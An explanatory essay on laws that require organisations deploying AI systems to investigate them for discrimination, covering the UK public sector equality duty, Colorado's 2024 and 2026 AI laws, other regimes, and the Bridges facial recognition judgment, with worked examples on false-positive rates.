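# Legal duties on deployers to investigate their own AI systems for harm

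## What a duty to investigate requires and where it came from

Some laws give organisations that use AI systems a duty to investigate those systems for harm without waiting for a complaint. Discrimination law usually relies on the injured person to notice a problem, object, and perhaps sue. Suppose that a council's fraud-detection software wrongly flags a woman's claim for housing benefit. She sees a late payment and a letter asking for more documents. She can complain about the software only if she knows that the council used it, and even then she cannot tell whether it flags people like her more often than other claimants. The council can find out, because it holds the records of everyone the software has scored.

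Public notices do not always make people aware that an AI system is being used on them. South Wales Police put signs on its vans and handed out cards when it tried out live facial recognition. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal still thought it reasonable to suppose that many of the people whose faces the police scanned were unaware of it.

The council in the example is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The *provider*, usually called the *developer* in US laws, is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Neither can easily do all the checking alone, because the provider knows what data it used to build the system and the deployer knows where the system is used and on whom.

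### Negative and positive duties

Most discrimination law consists of negative duties, which forbid an employer or a public body to discriminate. A positive duty requires it to find out whether it might be discriminating. The Court of Appeal said the purpose is to stop a public authority from inadvertently overlooking information that it should take into account. A deployer that never checks its software breaches the positive duty, even if the software happens to treat everyone fairly and the deployer has therefore met the negative duty.

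The deployer mostly has to look for indirect discrimination. Acas, the public body that advises on British employment law, describes this as a rule or way of working that applies to everybody but leaves some people worse off because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability. It doesn't have to be intentional. Section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010* applies to a "provision, criterion or practice", which looks broad enough to cover a scoring rule in software. The nearest US term is *disparate impact*.

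An unequal effect is not automatically unlawful, because the organisation may be able to justify the rule. Hansard (2000), the official record of parliamentary debates, records an example that the Home Secretary Jack Straw gave MPs. A man from abroad applied for a government training course that required work experience in Britain, which he could not have had. The courts upheld the condition because the course depended on that experience and the man's racial origin had nothing to do with it. So a deployer that finds a gap between groups has reason to investigate further and may have a legal problem.

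Individual complaints are a poor way of finding such gaps. Fredman and Spencer (2006), in *Delivering Equality*, a submission to two British government reviews, listed six limits of a system that depends on them. Several bear directly on software:

- Where nobody complains, unlawful discrimination goes unaddressed, and the organisations that do end up in court are not necessarily the worst.
- The complainant has to prove that a particular perpetrator caused the inequality and that she herself suffered from it.
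- A complaint looks back at one past decision and does not automatically change the next policy.

Under a positive duty, they argued, evidence of inequality between groups is enough to require a response. The organisation is responsible because it can put things right, whether or not it caused the problem. This matters for a deployer that bought its software from someone else and did not create the fault.

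A duty to investigate does not replace the right to complain. *The Way Forward*, an article on the British discrimination Acts of the 1970s, points out that the individual right of action let victims seek a remedy without waiting for a public body to act for them. A positive duty does not compensate the woman with the late payment, but it can catch the error before it reaches her, or in the many cases where the claimant never learns of it.

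### The Lawrence Inquiry and the Act of 2000

Britain's positive duty grew out of a failed murder investigation. On 22 April 1993, attackers stabbed Stephen Lawrence, an 18-year-old Black student, to death as he waited for a bus in south-east London. No one had been convicted by 1997, when the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, appointed a former High Court judge, Sir William Macpherson, to hold an inquiry. It sat in public for 69 days and heard 88 witnesses.

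Straw presented the findings to the Commons on 24 February 1999. Hansard (1999) records that the inquiry blamed professional incompetence, a failure of leadership and "institutional racism", which it defined as an organisation's "collective failure" to serve people properly because of their colour, culture or ethnic origin. Unwitting prejudice, ignorance or thoughtlessness could cause such a failure. The inquiry added that it did not think all police officers were racist, or that the Metropolitan Police's policies were. This left a gap in the law, because a court that has to identify a culprit can do little about a failure of the whole organisation.

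The Race Relations Act 1976 was poorly suited to fill the gap. Its ban on discrimination applied to public bodies mainly when they did the kinds of things a private person might do, so it missed much of what only the state does. Section 71 imposed an early positive duty, but only on local authorities. The government promised to extend the Act to all public services, but its first Bill, published in December 1999, left out indirect discrimination in the newly covered functions. Ministers had worried that proper policies would face routine legal challenges. Brightmine's guide for employers, *Race Relations (Amendment) Act*, quotes a more reassuring view, that the courts had so far given public authorities "a fair wind" in such cases. Hansard records that by 27 January 2000 the government had given way and was proposing to add indirect discrimination. On the same day, Straw announced a positive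 duty to promote race equality.

The wording of that duty changed once more before it became law. An earlier draft required public authorities to make arrangements for having regard to equality. On 30 October 2000, according to Hansard, the minister Paddy Tipping replaced this with an obligation to actually have regard to it, and said that the change put more weight on the outcome than on the process. Simon Hughes, an MP who supported the clause, said it was "not a matter of waiting for the court case". The opposition MP David Lidington asked what councils would have to do that they were not doing already. Tipping replied that a council should measure whether Black and Asian residents were taking up meals on wheels and, if they were not, find out why.

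The *Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000* therefore required each listed body, "in carrying out its functions", to have "due regard" to the need to end unlawful racial discrimination and to promote equal opportunity and good relations between racial groups. A week after the Act received Royal Assent, a Commons motion by King (2000), *Race Relations (Amendment) Bill*, called on public authorities to examine both their policies and the outcome of those policies, as the Lawrence Inquiry had urged. 187 MPs signed the motion. The duty took effect on 2 April 2001 (Brightmine, *The new duty to promote race equality*).

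The barrister Karon Monaghan called this a move away from a fault-based scheme, in a passage that the Court of Appeal quoted with emphasis in 2020. The older scheme was fault-based in that it required proof that a particular body had committed an unlawful act, although indirect discrimination had never required a bad motive. The new duty applied before anyone had proved such an act.

Parliament later widened the duty beyond race. It is now the public sector equality duty (PSED) in section 149 of the *Equality Act 2010*, under which public authorities must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations. In *Equality Act 2010 and the Public Sector Equality Duty*, guidance it last reviewed in August 2026, the Department for Education still tells public bodies to consider how their decisions affect the people the Act protects.

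Straw said in 2000 that the positive duty was for public bodies, not the private sector. Fredman and Spencer left open whether such a duty should extend to private firms, but they urged the government's reviews to give the question some priority because those firms employed more than three quarters of the workforce. Because the duty is limited to public bodies, a British bank or private employer that uses a scoring tool is generally subject only to the Act's negative duties, unless it is carrying out a public function.

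### Process and outcome

Tipping's remark about outcomes overstated what the text required. In 2008, in *Baker and Others, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State*, a case about planning permission for Gypsy encampments, Lord Justice Dyson held that the race duty was "not a duty to achieve a result" but a duty to have due regard to the need to achieve one. He called the distinction vital. Under such a duty, a council is judged on how it decided to use its software, not on whether the software treats groups equally.

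A public authority that tests its software, finds a disparity between groups, weighs it conscientiously and keeps using the software may therefore have complied with the PSED, although someone could still sue it for indirect discrimination. An authority that never checks whether its software is fair may have broken the PSED even if the software is fair.

Fredman and Spencer objected to the first of these because an authority could pay due regard and then decide to do nothing. A court, they wrote, would be unlikely to intervene unless the decision was wholly unreasonable or perhaps disproportionate. They wanted a duty to take "such steps as are necessary and proportionate" to eliminate discrimination and move progressively towards equality. Parliament kept "due regard" in 2010. The Court of Appeal later defended it, arguing that good processes tend to produce better-informed decisions and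 make authorities accountable whatever the result. That seems right, but only if somebody learns something from the process.

Fredman and Spencer reported that the race duty had easily become "an exercise in procedure and paperwork", and that most public bodies had not reviewed their practices as Parliament intended. They were campaigning for a stronger law and relied partly on opinions from a government consultation, so their account is weaker evidence than a measurement would be. They also explained how the law allowed this to happen. Ministers could add specific duties to the general one, and these required an authority to have a race equality scheme setting out its *arrangements* for consultation, impact assessment and monitoring, but not to carry them out. An authority could therefore satisfy the specific duties with a document. These were also the duties that the Commission for Racial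 Equality could most easily enforce, because the *Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000* let it serve compliance notices only for breaches of them.

### Errors, thresholds and denominators

Tipping's councillor with the meals on wheels would have needed to know how many people in each group received meals and how many could have. A deployer investigating its software needs the equivalent two numbers for each group.

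Many AI systems produce a score. In facial recognition, the score expresses how likely two pictures are to show the same face, and the software reports a match when the score passes a *threshold*. A *false positive* is a mistaken match or flag, such as an alert for a passer-by who is not on the police watchlist. A *false negative* is a missed match or flag, such as when someone on the watchlist walks past without triggering an alert. Raising the threshold generally gives fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite. The manufacturer usually suggests a value, but the Court of Appeal noted that most facial recognition systems let the user change it. A deployer can therefore partly control how many errors of each kind the system makes.

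The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be matched whom the system matches anyway. To calculate it one needs the number of all such people who passed the camera, including the great majority who set off no alert. An invented example shows why. A camera scans 10,000 people who are not on the watchlist and produces 24 false alerts, 18 for white people and 6 for Black people. The alerts alone suggest that white people have more to complain of. Here are two crowds that could have produced them:

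| | White people scanned | False alerts | Rate | Black people scanned | False alerts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd A | 9,000 | 18 | 0.20% | 1,000 | 6 | 0.60% |
| Crowd B | 7,500 | 18 | 0.24% | 2,500 | 6 | 0.24% |

A police force that keeps only a list of its alerts cannot tell whether Black passers-by were three times as likely as white ones to set off a false alert, or equally likely. The list leaves out everyone who passed without setting off an alert.

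The choice of denominator also changes what the overall figure means. Suppose 40 wanted people walked past as well, and the system caught 30 of them. Its false negative rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Of its 54 alerts, 24 were wrong, which is 44%. Its false positive rate is 24 out of 10,000, or 0.24%. Someone selling the system will prefer the 0.24% figure, and someone campaigning against it will prefer the 44%. Both are correct, and phrases such as "false alarm rate" can refer to either.

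False negatives are harder to count for a hiring tool, because employers seldom learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. An investigator can still compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants whom the tool selects. Here too, the denominator should include rejected applicants.

### Three legal designs

Laws that oblige deployers to investigate mostly follow one of three designs, or mix them.

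The PSED is an open duty to make reasonable enquiries. The Court of Appeal explained that the duty depends on the context and does not demand the impossible, but that an authority must take reasonable steps to find out what it may not yet know about the likely effect of its plans on people with protected characteristics. Because the duty is so open, it can cover technology that nobody mentioned in the debates of 2000. It also leaves deployers uncertain, since they may learn that they enquired too little only when a court tells them.

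A legislature can instead prescribe a calculation, as New York City did with Local Law 144, which requires a yearly independent audit of certain hiring tools for bias by sex and race. Everyone then knows what to compute, and outsiders can compare the results. But such a rule does not require the deployer to compute anything else, so a tool that marks down disabled applicants could still pass the audit.

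The remaining design obliges organisations to keep a file containing a written assessment made before use and monitoring records for as long as the system runs. The EU AI Act relies heavily on this design. A file can record changes in a system that a single test would miss, and inspectors can read it. This design also most closely resembles the race equality scheme, and organisations face the same temptation to describe investigations instead of doing them.

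For each design, the evidence has to show whether deployers really investigate or only produce the required documents. In a real investigation, deployers seek information that could change their decision and are prepared to act on it.

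## Working out which duty applies

A deployer can usually work out which law binds it by answering five questions. The same piece of software can produce different answers. Suppose a private retailer with its head office in London buys a tool that scores job applicants and uses it to hire in London, Paris, New York and Denver.

### The five questions

The retailer should first check whether it is a public body or, like a company that runs a prison, carries out a public function. Neither is true, so the PSED does not bind it. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds only federal departments, and memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, binds only federal agencies.

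The next question is where the affected people are, which often matters more than where the company has its head office. The EU AI Act applies to a deployer outside the EU if the system's output is for use inside it. Whether New York City's Local Law 144 applies depends mainly on where the job is. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the state's new law on automated decisions, covers businesses operating in Colorado. It protects job applicants who live there and anyone else seeking an opportunity there.

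The retailer then has to look at what the software helps to decide. Local Law 144 covers only hiring and promotion. Colorado's law covers education, employment, renting or buying a home, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, including public benefits. It also has exceptions, including one for fraud prevention, so software like the council's in the earlier example, which flags suspicious benefit claims, might be exempt even though benefits are on the list. The PSED is not limited to listed types of decision.

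How much of the decision a human makes is harder to judge. Suppose the interview counts for 50% of an applicant's mark, the software's score for 30% and the CV for 20%. New York City's rules cover a score used alongside other criteria only if it outweighs each of them or overrules a human conclusion, so they probably don't cover this one. Employers make that judgement themselves. Colorado's law covers any output that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. A 30% weight plainly meets that test. Under the EU AI Act, a tool that scores individual applicants is high-risk whatever weight the employer gives it.

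Last, the retailer has to check whether the rule is in force. EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Colorado's law starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

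| | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | What the deployer must do | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK (PSED; not Northern Ireland) | Public authorities, and private bodies carrying out public functions | Carrying out any function, with or without AI | Have due regard to equality, which includes reasonable enquiries into likely effects | April 2011 (race: April 2001) |
| EU (AI Act) | Public and private deployers | Using a high-risk system, for example in hiring or credit scoring | Follow the provider's instructions, oversee, monitor and keep logs; public bodies and some private ones also assess effects on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products |
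| New York City (Local Law 144) | Employers and employment agencies | A tool that largely determines hiring or promotion decisions | Obtain a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates | 2023 |
| Colorado (SB 26-189) | Anyone doing business in the state | An output that materially influences a decision on the state's list | Give notice, explain adverse decisions, allow correction of data and offer human review | 1 January 2027 |
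| Canada (Directive) | Federal departments | A system that makes or supports an administrative decision | Assess impact before use, publish the result and test for bias | April 2020 |
| US federal government (M-25-21) | Federal agencies | An output that is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Test before use, assess impact and monitor | April 2026 |

So in December 2026, none of these six regimes requires the retailer to test its tool for bias, although it still must not discriminate in any of the four cities.

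### What Colorado enacted in 2024

Colorado came close to imposing a general duty to look on private deployers. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. It concerned *algorithmic discrimination*, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system. A deployer whose system was a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters would have had to:

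- use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination;
- run a risk management programme that set out the procedures and staff for finding and reducing those risks;
- complete an impact assessment, repeat it every year, and do it again within 90 days of a substantial change to the system;
- review each system at least once a year to ensure that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination;
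- notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that it had.

Several provisions favoured deployers that investigated their own systems. A deployer that complied with the Act's requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut this. Self-testing to find discrimination did not itself count as discrimination. A firm that found and cured a violation through internal review had a defence if it also followed a recognised risk framework.

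The impact assessment was less demanding than it sounds. A deployer had to analyse whether the system posed foreseeable risks and list any metrics it used, but only "to the extent reasonably known by or available to the deployer". It did not have to calculate selection rates for men and women or any other groups, and could probably have copied much of the assessment from the developer's paperwork. The yearly review would have been harder to complete through paperwork alone, because a deployer can hardly ensure that a system isn't discriminating without comparing its results for different groups. The attorney general could demand the assessments, but the Act exempted them from the state's open records law.

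### What replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. They could not agree on how, and instead postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to the Denver radio station KYGO. The 2024 Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026, before the new start date, Polis signed SB 26-189, which had passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1 (LawFuel, 2026).

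SB 26-189 removed all five duties listed above. From 1 January 2027 a deployer must tell people that it uses automated technology in important decisions, which it can do with a prominent public notice or link. When a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the part the technology played in it. The person can ask for more information about the system, for a way to correct wrong personal data, and for a human to reconsider the decision. The deployer must keep records of its compliance for three years.

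Colorado's 2024 Act already had most of the individual rights in SB 26-189, so the state did not gain them in exchange for giving up investigation. Under the 2024 Act, deployers would have had to notify people before a decision, give the principal reasons for an adverse one, let people correct their data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. SB 26-189 requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a description of the decision instead of the principal reasons for it. It is stricter about the human reviewer, who must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output.

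Colorado's rights to correction and review also arise only after an adverse outcome, whereas people in California will be able to opt out of automated decisions in advance, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) points out.

### xAI's lawsuit and federal pressure

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026 to block the 2024 Act. Its complaint was largely about the duties on developers. It argued that they would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", in breach of the constitutional right to free speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). The company also claimed that the Act was too vague, burdened trade between states and denied equal protection, as Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains.

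The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The 2024 Act's definition of discrimination excluded efforts to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and the department argued on equal protection grounds that such provisions classified people unconstitutionally. LawFuel describes this as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law.

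On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the 2024 Act, or a law replacing it in that legislative session, for violations occurring up to 14 days after a ruling on a motion xAI had yet to file. Two law firms disagree about the deadline for filing that motion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) puts it at 11 June 2026, four weeks after the new law was signed. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* (2026) counts the four weeks from the final adoption of rules under the old or new law.

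McDermott is probably right, because Davis Wright Tremaine's quotation leaves out part of the order at the point where McDermott mentions the rules. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt them, so the deadline could fall as late as the end of January, and violations in the new law's first weeks might go unpunished. It is uncertain whether xAI will pursue the case. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, an article by the privacy group EPIC, notes that SB 26-189 removed many of the disputed provisions and may have made some or all of the claims moot.

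The Justice Department's intervention was part of a wider campaign. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) links it to a December 2025 executive order, which set up a task force to litigate over AI laws, and to a national legislative framework of March 2026. In July, Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported a further federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier. None of this has stopped SB 26-189, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still expected it to start on time.

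### The case for repeal

Supporters of the repeal did not deny that software can discriminate, but they thought the 2024 Act was a poor way to prevent it. Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime". Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) and said he had maybe been "a little bit ahead of my time". In *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado Senate Democrats promised a law that would protect consumers while "not being onerous" for developers and businesses.

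The argument from cost is plausible, but no figures support it. Because the 2024 Act never took effect, nobody could measure what compliance cost or what it achieved. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs for the new law either. A yearly assessment of every system would have taken staff time, although a deployer could have covered comparable systems in one document.

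Complaints about cost continued after Colorado removed the assessments. The attorney general's draft rules for SB 26-189 create "more operational work than the statutes suggest", according to Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026), and Crenshaw asked for at least twelve more months to comply. Notices also become more expensive as a firm rejects more people, whereas assessing a tool costs roughly the same for 500 applicants as for 50,000. Cost is therefore a fair reason to exempt deployers that make few decisions from assessments, but a weaker reason to exempt those that make many.

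The complaint about vagueness is stronger. The 2024 Act required deployers to guard against foreseeable discrimination but did not specify what to calculate or how large a gap between groups was too large. Deployers would have known which documents to produce, but not how to tell whether a system had passed its yearly review. Legislators could have fixed this by prescribing a calculation, as New York City did.

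SB 26-189 has vague terms of its own, such as "commercially reasonable" and "materially influence", and lawyers cannot easily tell whether it covers more systems than the old Act or fewer. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the threshold may be lower than before. The wording also supports the opposite reading, because the old Act covered an output that assisted a decision and *could* alter it, while the new one covers only an output that *does* affect the outcome.

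The critics' concern for small firms was their weakest argument. The 2024 Act excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk programme, the impact assessments and the yearly review if they used the system as the developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and passed on any suitable assessment the developer had given them. A lender with 30 staff that trained a credit model on its own customers' data would have lost the exemption. A small shop with a standard hiring tool could have kept it, but would still have owed reasonable care and the required notices. SB 26-189 also has no exemption from notices for small firms.

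### Whether notices can replace investigation

The main objection to SB 26-189 is that it hands the work of investigating back to the person the software rejected. At the signing, Senate President James Coleman, another sponsor, said that he had once applied for a job as Rashad and heard nothing, then applied again two weeks later as James and got it, according to CBS News. He found the problem by comparing the two applications. Under the new law, he would receive a notice about the software's role in the first rejection, but no information about how an application under another name had done.

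The same is true on a larger scale. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply to the retailer in Denver, and its tool leads it to shortlist 120 of the men (30%) and 72 of the women (18%). Each of the 328 rejected women can learn that a score played a part and what kinds of data went into it. Her data may all be correct, and the law gives her no right to correct the score itself. A reviewer who reads her file can correct a mistake about her. A reviewer who handles dozens of these appeals may begin to suspect a pattern, but nobody is required to calculate the two shortlisting rates. The retailer could do so in an afternoon if it knows the sex of its applicants.

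Notices are still worth having, because applicants can spot errors such as a wrong address or a misread employment record better than anyone. The American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition both testified for the bill (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Their support is some evidence in the bill's favor, since they speak for people whom a biased tool might harm, but they may simply have preferred a weaker law to one that was unlikely to survive.

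Goodwin offers a better defence of the repeal by arguing that firms may keep testing because of the new liability rules. In discrimination cases under state law, SB 26-189 divides liability between developer and deployer according to their share of the fault, and it voids most contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. A deployer can no longer rely on its supplier to cover the damages, so it has reason to find out how the tool behaves.

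This incentive depends on somebody suing, and SB 26-189 creates no new right to sue. A rejected applicant would have to use existing discrimination law, with little evidence about how the tool treats other people. A cautious company might even decide that a test showing a gap would help a future claimant more than it would help the company. The 2024 Act had some of this problem too, because deployers had to notify the attorney general only once they discovered discrimination. But it also required a yearly review, so deployers had to look for discrimination.

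Public enforcement of Colorado's SB 26-189 is unlikely to make deployers investigate their systems. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time post. Until 2030, deployers will usually get 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue. The department has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, though Crenshaw considers that promise too vague to plan around. In any case, a deployer does not violate the act merely by failing to compare its results for men and women.

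Whether private deployers should have a general duty to investigate therefore depends mostly on whether anyone else can find such gaps. Applicants cannot, and an attorney general with only part of one employee's time for this work can examine very few systems. Fredman and Spencer's argument against relying on complaints applies equally to a private employer's software and a council's.

Colorado's 2024 Act was probably the wrong version of the duty, because it required extensive documentation but no specific measurement. A narrower law could require deployers that make thousands of decisions a year to compare outcomes by group and explain large differences. That would address much of the complaint about cost and most of the complaint about vagueness. Colorado already expects insurers to check their algorithms for unfair discrimination under a separate law, so the state evidently thinks private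 firms can do such work. The harder practical problem is getting the data, because many firms do not know their applicants' race or disability status and would have to ask or estimate.

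## Making enquiries when the supplier withholds information: the Bridges judgment

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice, when he was close to a police van in a busy shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition the following March. The force's system immediately deletes the facial data of anyone who does not match the watchlist, so the force could not check his account and accepted it. Bridges sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty, challenging the force's use of live facial recognition both on those two days and in general.

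The software was NeoFace Watch, made by NEC. According to the Court of Appeal, the force had used it on about 50 occasions and may have compared around 500,000 faces with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Bridges won on three of his five grounds of appeal. Two of these concerned privacy and data protection, and the other, Ground 5, concerned the PSED.

Under Ground 5, Bridges complained that the police force had never found out whether NeoFace Watch made more mistakes about women or people from ethnic minorities. He did not allege under this ground that the software was biased or that the police had discriminated against anyone.

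The force had written one equality impact assessment, in April 2017. It was headed "Initial Assessment", which meant only that nothing had come up that seemed to need further work. The force was not planning a fuller one. Bridges's lawyers originally criticised the document for considering direct but not indirect discrimination. At the appeal hearing they concentrated on the force's continuing failure to make enquiries, so their case no longer depended on what the police ought to have known in April 2017.

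### Why the lower court dismissed the claim

The Divisional Court heard the case first and dismissed it in September 2019, finding "an air of unreality" in the argument about the PSED. It said that the force had no specific reason in April 2017 to think that NeoFace Watch was less reliable for some groups than for others, and that there was still no firm evidence of this. Bridges's expert witness, the computer scientist Anil Jain, had written about facial recognition in general and had not examined this product. The court called it "mere speculation" to say that the force should have gathered more information.

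The judges were also reassured that an officer checked every match, that a police constable had reviewed the results and seen no bias, and that the force was keeping the matter under review, which they thought was the right approach during a trial of the technology. But they suggested that the force might now wish to consider investigating further.

Most of this would be a good answer to a claim of indirect discrimination, but a weaker one to a claim that nobody had checked for it.

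### The six principles

The appeal judges, Etherton, Sharp and Singh (2020), in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, started from six principles that Lord Justice McCombe had summarised in *Bracking*, a 2013 case about the PSED:

1. A public authority must fulfil the duty before and while it considers a policy.
2. It must do so in substance, with rigour and an open mind, and not by ticking boxes.
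3. It cannot delegate the duty.
4. The duty continues after the decision.
5. If the authority lacks relevant material, it must acquire it, which will often mean consulting the groups concerned.
6. Once it has rigorously considered the likely effect on equality, the authority decides how much weight to give each factor.

The PSED ruling in *Bridges* rested mainly on the duty to acquire missing material. Without that duty, an authority that knew nothing about its software would be legally safer than one that had tested it and found a problem. The Divisional Court had not cited any case on the PSED, which the appeal judges supposed was because nobody disputed the principles.

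### "There is no evidence of bias"

The Court of Appeal agreed that there was no evidence of racial or sexual bias in NeoFace Watch. But it said that to rely on this "was to put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop authorities overlooking information they don't yet have. A lack of evidence of bias means little if nobody has tested for it. Testing later found bias in different software, which British police use to search the Police National Database.

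It is less clear what obliges an authority to start investigating. The Divisional Court wanted a reason to suspect the particular product. The Court of Appeal relied partly on Jain's evidence that facial recognition programs in general can be biased, which suggests that known problems with a type of technology are enough to trigger the duty. But it also described the duty more broadly, as a duty to enquire into what an authority may not yet know about the effects of its plans.

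On the broad reading, a council might have to investigate software that times its traffic lights, but it would not have to investigate very hard. *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide that the Local Government Association wrote with two regulators and others, says that such purchases are less relevant to the PSED than tools for identifying potential criminal behaviour, and need less time and effort. The two readings rarely differ in practice for software that scores or identifies people, because a buyer can easily find published reports of bias in similar products.

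### "An officer checks every match"

Two people, including at least one police officer, had to decide to act on a match before the police stopped anybody. The Divisional Court called this check an important failsafe. The Court of Appeal held that it was irrelevant in principle, because the PSED is a duty of process. It added that people also misidentify faces, and that judges have to warn juries about this in criminal trials. Checking matches also did not give the force any information about bias in the software.

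The argument from principle is the least convincing of these. An officer who catches most false matches reduces the harm that biased software can do, and a force should consider that when deciding whether to use the software. But the force would first need to know how well officers' checks work. It could count how many false alerts its operators reject and compare the figures for Black and white people. On the day in the shopping street, two of the system's ten alerts were false. According to the judgment, there was no intervention in one of those two cases, which implies that officers did approach the other person.

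### "Our figures show no bias"

Police Constable Dominic Edgell had reviewed the force's deployments from mid-2017 to June 2018. The system had produced 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. He classed 98.5% of the false alerts (about 205) and 98% of the correct ones as "white north European". He concluded that he had seen no bias based on sex or ethnicity.

As the Court of Appeal pointed out, he was using the wrong statistics. He knew who had set off an alert but not who had walked past without setting one off. Suppose that the cameras scanned 50,000 people who were not on the watchlist. The same 208 false alerts could have come from either of these crowds:

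| Non-white people scanned | False alerts | Rate | White people scanned | False alerts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.30% | 49,000 | 205 | 0.42% |
| 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 49,800 | 205 | 0.41% |

If 1,000 of the 50,000 passers-by were non-white, the software's error rate was lower for them than for white people. If only 200 were non-white, its error rate for them was more than three times as high. The rates would be equal only if about 720 were non-white. Edgell's figures are consistent with all three possibilities, so they could not show whether the software was fair.

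Three false alerts are also too few to give a reliable rate. In the crowd with 200 non-white people, one more false alert among them would have raised their rate from 1.5% to 2%.

The figures for men and women did not look equal even on Edgell's own measure. Of 188 alerts for men, 124 were false (66%), compared with 84 of 102 for women (82%). Many of the false alerts for women involved two people whom the supplier would call "lambs", meaning people with such generic features that the software matches them unusually often. But the percentages don't establish that a woman walking past was more likely than a man to set off a false alert, because that depends on how many of the 50,000 passers-by were women. If half were women, 0.34% of the women and 0.50% of the men set off a false alert. If only 15,000 were women, as might happen near a rugby match, the rates were 0.56% for women and 0.35% for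 men.

The court accepted that the force could not have obtained the missing numbers, because the system deleted unmatched faces to protect people's privacy. The court may have accepted this too readily. The force kept its ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days, and someone could have used a sample to estimate how many men, women, white people and non-white people had passed the camera. The estimate would have been rough, and the force would have had to justify using the footage for this purpose.

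The difficulty did not excuse the force. The court said that the software might still have an inbuilt bias that needed testing, and that Edgell was not an expert on its technical aspects. A force can test for bias without knowing who is in a real crowd, for example by having volunteers walk past the camera, as later testing in Essex did.

### "The supplier has vouched for it"

On appeal the force relied heavily on a statement by Paul Roberts, who was in charge of facial recognition products at one of NEC's British subsidiaries. Roberts said the training data, the collection of faces from which the software had learned, contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities from different regions of the world. He would not disclose the data's precise make-up or sources because they were commercially sensitive.

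Jain replied that this was not enough to rule out bias and that somebody would have to evaluate the dataset thoroughly. The Court of Appeal declined to say which man was right. Bridges had brought a judicial review, in which judges decide whether a public body acted lawfully and do not normally settle scientific disagreements. It was enough that the police had "never sought to satisfy themselves", directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The court also noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement to respond to the lawsuit, not to comply with the PSED.

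The judges wrote that NEC's secrecy "may be understandable", but that it did not enable the force to discharge its own duty, which the force could not delegate. An authority can pay somebody else to do the testing, but it must judge for itself whether the evidence is good enough, and a supplier's refusal to provide any does not end that duty.

The argument about training data may have distracted from more useful evidence, the system's error rates. A balanced set of faces does not guarantee equal error rates, and a tester can measure error rates without seeing the training data. Jain said that confirming whether a system was biased would require, at a minimum, statistics such as the numbers of men and women in the dataset. That seems too strict, because any supplier could then make it impossible for its customers to comply by withholding those numbers. The court left customers a way to comply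 by accepting independent verification as an alternative.

### "It is only a trial"

The Court of Appeal held that the PSED is the same during a trial of the technology as at any other time. It said that acquiring the relevant information is, if anything, more important before or during a trial. The people who walked past the cameras had not volunteered, and the police made two arrests in the shopping street in December 2017.

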